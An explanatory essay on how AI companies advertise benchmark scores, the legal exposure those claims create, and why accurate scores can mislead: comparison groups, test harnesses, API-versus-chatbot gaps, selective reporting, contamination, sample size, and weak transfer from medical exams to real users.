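# Benchmark Scores in AI Marketing: Legal Warranties, Deceptive Claims and User Trust

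## What does a company claim when it advertises a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A model's benchmark score is most often the percentage of tasks it gets right. Companies that sell AI models also advertise these scores, leading launch announcements with them and turning them into product descriptions such as "passes the bar exam" or "PhD-level." Because people buy and use AI products partly because of such statements, a score can also matter legally. How much it matters depends on what the company claims, and a company can make several claims in one short sentence that includes a score.

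### Benchmarks and who runs them

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the late 1980s and DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded research that made ambitious promises about intelligent machines and wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. DARPA set concrete problems, published data for building systems, and judged the systems on data their builders had not seen. A benchmark in this tradition has four parts: a problem, a standard dataset split between training and evaluation, a metric that turns answers into a number, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and researchers regard it as solved. Benchmarks for today's language models mostly omit the training data but keep the other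 parts, using exam questions, programming tasks or puzzles as the problems and a rule for marking the answers.

A score of this kind is an average, so it has a margin of error. If a model answers a share $s$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For a score of 90% on a 200-question exam, that is about 2.1 percentage points, so the model's long-run rate on similar questions could plausibly be between 86% and 94%. The score also depends on the test setup, including the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

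Developers usually test their own models, but they also report results from benchmark owners and independent testers. For example, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), Google computed its own models' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It took the results on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation behind that test.

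Benchmark scores are rarely reported by more than one party. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organisations had reported scores for the same pairing, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases, though the models that several parties test may not be typical. A benchmark owned by an outside group is also not necessarily independent of the company advertising the score. In December 2024, OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a result on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership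 secret until the o3 release.

### From the system card to the news

Developers often first publish a score in a technical report or a system card, the document released with a model to report its tests, limits and risks. Google calls its version a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes its purpose as giving essential information, "including known limitations", and lists hallucinations (confident false statements) among them. It refers readers to another page for the test methods. The methods behind other scores can be harder to find. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting, tried to reconstruct how an older model, Gemini Flash 2.0, was tested. Even after combining developer documentation with a launch blog post, it could not establish the metric or the prompting strategy behind the scores.

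One example is an ARC-AGI-3 score from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, published two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which lets the model carry forward whatever notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's own interface, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

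OpenAI put the higher figure in the second paragraph of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. In a footnote to the results table, it states that its harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes do not specifically target this test. Below the tables, it adds that each score is the maximum at any effort level and that ChatGPT may give customers slightly different output. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a closed press briefing the same day with the words of that title, a claim that mentioned no test. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

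The press picked up both versions. The Next Web (2026) set the 99.9% beside the previous model's 7.8%. OpenAI's footnote mentions the special harness only for Astra, so the two figures may well come from different setups. In a summary of another of its stories, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the outlet wrote that Astra had "reached human parity" on the benchmark. The phrase came from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quoted in the launch post as saying "effectively reaching human parity". He based this on Astra acting more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Three days after the launch, Constantin (2026) reported both scores and explained the gap in the same outlet, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

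Nobody in this chain published a false number. OpenAI disclosed its setup, and the adapted harness may be closer to what paying customers get. But a reader who saw only the post's opening, the briefing or the news summary could not have known about the 62.7% score. Many buyers are in that position. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026), a study of a translation tool at an American emergency call centre, observes that most customers for language technology have little besides promotional material to judge it by.

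### Four things to hear in one sentence

Take an invented advertisement: "Model X scores 90% on a medical licensing exam." A reader may hear any of these in it:

- Model X got 90% on this exam, in this test.
- Model X is better than its rivals.
- Model X has the ability that the exam certifies in people.
- Model X will serve you as well as a doctor would.

To support the bare result, the company needs a record of which version of the model it tested, which questions it used, the test setup, and how the answers were graded. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompting settings. Sometimes the record is wrong in a way that matters to a buyer. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of the company's Llama 4 models that the "results were fudged a little bit", because the team had used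 different models for different benchmarks. The record also covers only the questions in the benchmark. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, inferring that Model X would also get about 90% on new questions of the same kind requires that the benchmark questions played no part in building the model, that they are independent draws from one source, and that there are enough of them.

A claim to beat the competition needs all of this for every competitor, under matching conditions, and launch tables often fall short. Google DeepMind states in *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* that rivals' results come from the rivals' own reports unless it notes otherwise. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables from four launches in a single week. On DeepSWE, a test of agentic coding, the new models scored 67.4%, 73.7%, 74.1% and 75.4%. These scores did not come from a single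 controlled experiment, though together they look like a leaderboard. On another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Claude Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Marie infers that the setups, scoring or versions of the test differed.

"Better than Model Y" can be a more reliable claim than "90%", provided somebody has tested both models the same way. When researchers rebuilt the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet from new pictures, models did 11% to 14% worse than before, but their ranking held.

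The claim about ability is different, because nobody can observe medical ability directly in a list of marked answers. With human candidates, we rely on a good deal of background knowledge to infer ability. They have been to medical school, and a person who can answer a written question about sepsis usually has related knowledge and skills that the question didn't test. It isn't obvious that any of this is true of a language model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a mismatch between how models behave in tests and the assumptions behind evaluation methods designed for people. For example, models can be highly sensitive even to input changes that weren't designed to mislead them.

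Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses legal questions to explain a logical problem that also arises in medicine. The 90% score fits the description "medical reasoning", but it fits "answering self-contained exam questions" and "recognising patterns from familiar question sources" just as well. All three descriptions fit the results on every exam item, but they lead to different predictions about the next patient. Another thousand questions of the same type would shrink the margin of error without showing which description is right. That requires other evidence, such as results on deliberately altered questions or on quite different medical tasks. Even then, the score can't be read as a percentage of ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on tests of AI agents, notes that a score of 82% does not mean that the agent has 82% of the intended ability.

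The promise of service like a doctor's is the most demanding, because almost everything about the claim has changed since the exam. Reynolds proposes describing any piece of evidence by five fields and checking whether they match at each step. For Model X they might look like this:

| Field | The exam | The promised service |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A base model | A product built on the model, with its own instructions, data and safeguards |
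| Cases | Written questions with the relevant facts supplied | Whatever patients ask, with facts missing or wrong |
| Conditions | The developer's test setup | A phone at home, or a busy clinic |
| Outcome | Share of answers marked correct | What happens to the patient |
| Period | The day of the test | Months of use, through updates |

Good evidence about a model's test performance and about how well people catch an AI tool's errors doesn't show that the final work is reliable. Reynolds supposes that a model answers 90% of questions about supplied text correctly, and that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an AI tool's drafts. Both findings can be true while the tool omits a controlling case, without any warning, on one request in five. A fifth of the final memos are then defective, and neither study would have measured the omissions.

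Court and colleagues found a real gap of this sort in a call centre's tool that, according to its promoters, let people text the 911 emergency line in 55 languages. When Arabic and Nepali speakers tried it, it covered only formal standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and only Nepali written in the Devanagari script, although local Nepali speakers text almost entirely in Latin letters. The software provider had given the centre's staff no evaluation data.

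A company can support the service claim more directly by testing the finished product on the real cases of the people who will use it and measuring the outcomes they care about. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study replaces the long inference from the benchmark. The company could then make a well-supported claim about that use without settling whether Model X "has" medical ability, and the claim would not depend on the exam score. The other way to support the service claim is to study whether exam scores predict results with patients.

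### Three legal routes

The law has no special category for benchmark scores. A dispute over one will usually take one of three legal routes, each open to different people.

Under contract law, a seller's statement of fact about a product can become a warranty, a promise that the product must match. If it does not match, the buyer, such as the clinic that paid for Model X or an individual subscriber, can sue. Some American states extend this right to certain other people, such as members of the buyer's household. The buyer can sue without having been injured and even if the seller did not mean to mislead, because the complaint is that the product differs from what the seller promised. Much depends on whether a score in a launch post was part of the deal.

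Advertising law concerns what a claim leads people to believe, and whether that belief is true and supported by evidence. Public authorities can act without waiting for a customer to sue. These include the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in the United States, and consumer authorities in European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Competitors in the United States can also sue, so it is risky for a company to say its model is "better than its rivals" based on a table taken from another source. Consumers can't sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but state consumer protection laws often let them sue.

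A liability claim for harm belongs to the injured person, who may never have bought the product or seen the advertisement. A patient whose clinic followed bad advice from Model X might sue the clinic, the company that built the product, the developer of the underlying model, or all of them. The exam score would only be evidence of what the developer told people to expect and whether the clinic was reasonable to rely on it. Responsibility can be hard to assign. At the call centre that Court and colleagues visited, Microsoft supplied the translation service, another company sold the software, the city ran the line, and the dispatchers read translations they mostly could not check.

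## How can an accurate score give a false picture?

A company can report a score correctly and still leave readers believing something false about its product. Usually the company knows something about the test that readers don't, such as who else took the exam or how many versions of the model it tried first. Often one extra line next to the score would prevent the misunderstanding.

### The comparison group

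When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test many American states use to license lawyers. The exam is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written work. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave the score as 298 and placed it in "the top 10% of test takers". The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. Journalists and law professors widely repeated the top-10% claim, and a plaintiff has since cited the bar result in a lawsuit.

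A percentile depends on who else is in the comparison, and the organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, who ran the simulated exam with two people from the legal AI company Casetext, put GPT-4's score at 297. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so* (2023), they looked up the percentile for that score in a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. Their draft paper gave the percentile only in a footnote.

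February was an unlucky choice. Most people who sit the exam then are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021 there were 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers, and in 2023 the state's pass rate was 43% in February against 68% in July. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, worked out where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
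|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The lower two rows rest on estimates. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, so Martínez took their average for the whole exam to be 287.6. Nobody publishes the spread of their scores, but the pass rate gives it indirectly. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is

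$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

where $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ is the average, and $z$ is the point on the standard bell curve below which the failing share of candidates falls. With New York's pass rate, this gives a standard deviation of roughly 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above average, which beats about 62% of first-timers. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Leaving them out, GPT-4 beats (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%, of those who passed. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, but the paper's tables and text agree with this arithmetic.)

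GPT-4 did about as well overall as a typical new lawyer, with strong multiple-choice answers and weak essays. The essay score is less certain than the rest. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but found that the essay graders had no reported training as bar examiners, had no official rubric, and did not grade blind at first.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had hurt students' learning. Neither point addresses the objection about February, when most candidates had already failed once. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. It could have avoided the dispute by writing "298 points, where the most common pass mark is 270", which needs no comparison group.

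The result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. GPT-4 got about 76% of the multiple-choice questions right. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 got between 88.5% and 93.5% on a 200-question practice exam in March 2026. Descrybe sells a competing legal product and reported a score of 100% for it.

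Law professors at the University of Maryland use a cleaner comparison group by grading models on the same curve as their own students. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo would have earned grades from B+ down to D on that curve, while OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s in spring 2025. A year later GPT-5.5 got two A+s and nothing below a B+, and TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing* (2026) quotes the professors as seeing no noticeable gain over o3. These exam grades do not measure how well the models do real legal work.

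### The test setup

Martínez also tested GPT-4 on the same multiple-choice questions with two different prompts. It got 70.9% right when it was only asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was also told that this was a bar exam and given worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, the lower score would be in the 48th percentile and the higher one in the 82nd.

The setup makes a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, the test built from unfamiliar games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one adapted to OpenAI's interface. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, again with the adapted harness. It scored 70.3% with the standard one, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

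The summary list in ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, without naming the harness, and the earlier GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the 7.8% came from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Readers of the list see a jump of 92 points between the two models. With the standard harness for both, the jump is about 62 points, which is still very large.

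The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. In the same list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, just behind GPT-6.2. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 scored 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The harness matters so much because a model that can keep only its own notes has to work out again anything it didn't write down. In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and were all at least 96.7% with the adapted harness.

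When OpenAI published its own higher score for GPT-5.6, it argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. That is true, and customers who build on OpenAI's interface can use the same features. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes a comparison fair. It now reports both results on its leaderboard, each labelled with its harness. It regards one as a measure of how models compare under the same minimal interface, and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Either score might be the right one for a particular buyer. Putting one company's adapted score next to another's standard score can mislead readers, but naming the harness beside each score is enough to prevent that.

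### The product on sale

Most people use AI models through a chatbot, but researchers often test them through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests directly to a model. A chatbot adds hidden instructions, safety filters, web search and other layers between the user and the model.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the ordinary website. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts both ways, drawn from nine benchmarks covering general knowledge and reasoning, social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They ran every prompt five times through each, using a fresh browser window with memory turned off and submitting the API and website prompts within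 seconds of each other. They turned off web search and other tools for ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so they added an instruction not to use it.

All seven systems did worse through the website than through the API. The average gap was 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1, so the true average plausibly lies between about 1 and 6 points. Gaps for individual systems ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. For a model that scores 95% through the API, a loss of 3.4 points would raise errors from 50 to 84 per thousand questions.

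Some individual gaps were far larger. One test presents a personal dispute twice, with the moral roles reversed the second time, and checks whether the model takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on it through the API than on the website. The models' rankings also differed between the API and the website. On a common-sense reasoning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku by 5.1 points through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead on the website. Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.52, where 1 would mean identical order.

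The cause is still unclear. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions to their API requests, the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than 3.4. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings did not explain the gap either, and the researchers could not confirm that the website and the API served exactly the same version of each model. This uncertainty matters much less to a subscriber than to a researcher looking for the cause, because the subscriber gets the weaker answers either way.

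Better reasons for caution are that the study tested only one paid subscription plan per company and used standard test questions rather than real conversations. The layers around the model may help more in conversations than on an exam. Companies have also released newer models since the study.

In a note below Astra's results, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. A company that sells a chatbot would do better to publish the chatbot's own score. If that is too expensive, the minimum Wang and colleagues propose is to state how the testers accessed the model.

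### Scores left out of the announcement

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rating was high enough for second place, but it belonged to what Meta called an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, not the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters. The public version ranked 32nd when the site added it. Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of custom variants.

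*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena replied that this was fair because any company could submit as many models as it liked. That is a reasonable answer to Meta's rivals, but it doesn't help someone reading a launch post, because picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if each test is run properly.

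Suppose a company builds 27 equally good variants, each with a long-run accuracy of 90%, and tests each on 200 fresh questions. The standard error of each score is about 2.1 points. By luck alone, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true accuracy, at roughly 94%. The company can truthfully announce the 94%, but the same variant will probably score about 90% on the next 200 questions.

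Yann LeCun's later remark that the Llama 4 team "fudged" its results a little fits this pattern. If the team used different models for different benchmarks, as LeCun said, each score could be accurate for the model that earned it, even though no single model earned them all. Branford and Kraft call this an admitted manipulation. The company would have exposed it by disclosing how many variants it tried and whether the version on sale earned each score.

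Picking the best result doesn't always matter much. OpenAI reports Astra's highest score across effort levels, and its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the "high" setting, compared with 98.6% at the top setting. A reader who knows both scores can see that the choice made little difference.

The makers of a benchmark can also distort its scores by how they choose the questions. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Benchmarking is Broken*. Suppose two models each solve half of all the tasks of some kind. If the test contains only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A looks far superior. Wohnig and colleagues object on these grounds to Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage and can make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. The organisers chose hard questions because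 they wanted to test what AI cannot yet do. But a company that compares its new model with one of the five in a launch table should mention how the questions were chosen.

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. It can be unintentional. MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has been public for years, and so have many web pages that discuss its questions. A model that has memorized the answers will score well on the test even if it can't answer similar questions it hasn't seen.

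One way to measure the effect is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) did this in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans* with 100 MMLU questions and six models, replacing the name of each key person or thing with a description. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points each, while GPT-4o lost nothing. Accuracy fell most on law and ethics questions, by 19.8 points in each subject.

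This experiment is weak evidence for any precise number. With 100 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. The reported average loss is also inconsistent, at 7.0 points in one place and 11.5 in the breakdown by subject. GPT-4o wrote the reworded questions and was the only model that held up on them. It also scored 8.9 points higher on a milder paraphrase than on the originals, so some of the rewriting may have made the questions clearer to GPT-4o and harder for the others. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how the study ran or marked that model.

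Reddy M and Karmakar also searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and, for 13.8% of them, found pages with substantially overlapping wording and the right answer. Companies could have trained on those questions, but the search doesn't show that they did. The researchers estimated, rather than measured, that contamination adds about four points to MMLU scores, by multiplying accuracy by the share of questions found and by a fixed 0.4.

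In another test, the researchers hid a wrong answer option and asked the models to fill it in. The models reproduced the missing text word for word 14.2% of the time on average. This is harder to explain without prior exposure to the questions, although some MMLU questions use stock options such as "True, False" that anyone could complete.

Developers usually reply that they check their training data for test questions. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it had searched for questions from each benchmark and had used separate exams for its final results. Such searches can miss paraphrases, translations and discussions of a question. Wohnig and colleagues mention allegations that Meta trained Llama 4 on paraphrased test questions. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied at the time that the company had trained on test sets. Outsiders can't settle the matter without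 access to the training data.

A stronger protection is to keep the questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports top scores only on unpublished sets of tasks. Secrecy depends on who holds the questions, though. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI, which had funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, promised only verbally not to train on its problems. Wohnig and colleagues point out that everyone also has to trust the owner to choose and mark questions that nobody else can see.

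Buyers would find it useful to see the date the questions became public next to the date the model's training data ends. A score on questions written after the training data ends would be even more useful.

### Too few questions

Even with a fair setup and fresh questions, a score is an estimate from a limited sample. Take an advertised accuracy of 90%. On 100 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 100} = 0.03$, or 3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

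$$90\% \pm 1.96 \times 3.0 \approx 84.1\% \text{ to } 95.9\%$$

On 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.95 points:

$$90\% \pm 1.96 \times 0.95 \approx 88.1\% \text{ to } 91.9\%$$

Ten times as many questions make the interval only about three times narrower, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. This simple formula is also slightly inaccurate for small samples with scores near 100%. The more careful Wilson interval is 82.6% to 94.5% for the 100 questions and almost the same as before for the 1,000. This means 100 questions are too few to distinguish a model that gets 1 in 18 wrong from one that gets 1 in 6 wrong.

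In Descrybe's bar exam comparison, ChatGPT got 187 of 200 questions right and Gemini got 184, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so the test doesn't show which model is better. Claude scored 5 points below ChatGPT, which is a borderline difference. Because all the models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but it requires the individual answers.

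Descrybe's own product answered all 200 questions correctly. The simple formula doesn't work for a perfect score because it gives a margin of error of zero. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of questions, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5% for the error rate. The result is therefore consistent with an error rate anywhere from zero to 1 in 67 on such questions.

Repeating the same test does not solve this problem. Martínez ran GPT-4 50 times on the same 200 bar questions and reported an accuracy of 75.6%, with an interval from 74.7% to 76.4%. That interval would be right for 10,000 independent answers, but there were only 200 different questions. It shows how stable GPT-4's score is on this exam. For a new exam of the same length, the uncertainty is about 6 points either way.

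Descrybe acknowledges that vendors' tests of their own products invite scrutiny, so it published its methods and invited others to repeat the test. Repeating the test could catch mistakes in marking or setup, but another run on the same 200 questions would not reduce the margin of error that comes from having so few. To judge a small lead, readers need the number of questions and the margin of error alongside the score.

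## Does passing an exam predict performance in practice?

A developer can avoid every problem in the previous section by writing plenty of fresh questions, describing the test setup, and testing the same product that it sells. Buyers then know how well the product does on that exam, but most of them want to know how well it will do at work. For human professionals, an exam result is a reasonable guide to performance at work.

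### Why an exam can certify a person

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Transfer is how well a test score predicts results in real work. A test can have one without the other. For example, a written driving test can measure knowledge of the road rules well but predict crashes poorly.

An exam can only sample what a doctor needs to know, and examiners rely on the candidates' shared training to infer the rest. They don't check whether a candidate would give the same answer if the options came in a different order, or would admit to not having seen an X-ray, because they can take that for granted. Other parts of the training cover what a written exam can't. In Kenya, for example, clinical officers, who deliver much of the primary care, spend three years in academic training and then a year in a supervised internship.

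A language model that passes the same exam has had no internship. It can know more medical facts than most doctors and still fail at something that no examiner thought to test. Its score still shows how well it answers exam questions, but it is weaker evidence than a doctor's score would be about the rest of the job.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, distinguish two ways of reading a high score. On one reading, it is a sign of a hidden general ability, such as intelligence, that will also show up elsewhere. On the other, which they defend, what matters is average performance across the tasks people actually have:

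$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, and $Q$ describes how often each kind of task comes up. An exam score estimates the average of $f_M(t)$ over $Q$ only if the exam questions resemble a random draw from $Q$, and multiple-choice questions about clear-cut cases usually don't.

Dhar and colleagues also compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a site where visitors vote for the better answer, and found that higher puzzle scores did not reliably go with higher ratings. This is only modest evidence about practice, because LMArena is itself a benchmark that rewards answers voters like.

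### Right answers without the picture

Construct validity is easier to check than transfer because researchers can alter an exam and see what happens to the score. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper, did this with multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. Six models answered the questions with and without the images.

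On the NEJM questions, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On the JAMA questions, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them, so most of its JAMA score can't be evidence that it reads medical images well.

Some of these questions can be answered from the text alone, so the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing among five options would give 20%, and the margin of error on 175 questions is about seven points, so luck doesn't explain the gap between 37.7% and 20%.

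Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. This suggests GPT-5 had been using the original set of options to guess the answer, perhaps because it had seen the questions in training or had learned which diagnoses tend to appear together. When GPT-5 could see the image, the same change made the questions easier, and its score rose to 90.9%.

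In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. Some of this drop may come from the new images being harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge. Shuffling the order of the options gave even weaker evidence. GPT-5's score fell 5.7 points without the images, which is within the margin of error, and rose a few points with them.

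GPT-4o got the lowest score in the study, 3.4% on the 175 questions without their images, because it mostly declined to answer. That may have been the most sensible behaviour, since a doctor who has not received the X-ray should also decline. But the scoring rule counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a company that wants a high score has a reason to build a model that guesses.

Newer models still did better than older ones under the stricter conditions, which suggests that the scores were not meaningless. Gu and colleagues regard this as a real though modest gain in ability. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be less affected by these conditions.

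### When people use the chatbot

In those tests the model worked alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested models with people using them. This randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether medical exam scores transfer to ordinary users.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios that could happen at home and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache during a night out at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one group each for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and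 Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice, giving 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
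| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, people chose correctly about 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 when the models worked alone, but this lead did not carry over to their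 users' choices.

The table shows that information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, and about 69% when they depended on what a participant told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant supplied more later.

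Accuracy also dropped after the model had mentioned the right condition. Participants named a correct condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so at most about half of the conversations in which the model suggested one led to a correct answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were right. Of the conditions that participants kept, 38.7% were right, hardly better than picking from the model's list at random. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab behind the study, as saying that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it".

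The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, it recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark, and in 56 of 60 comparisons they scored higher on the questions than their users did on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a buyer could not reliably estimate user performance by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam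 score.

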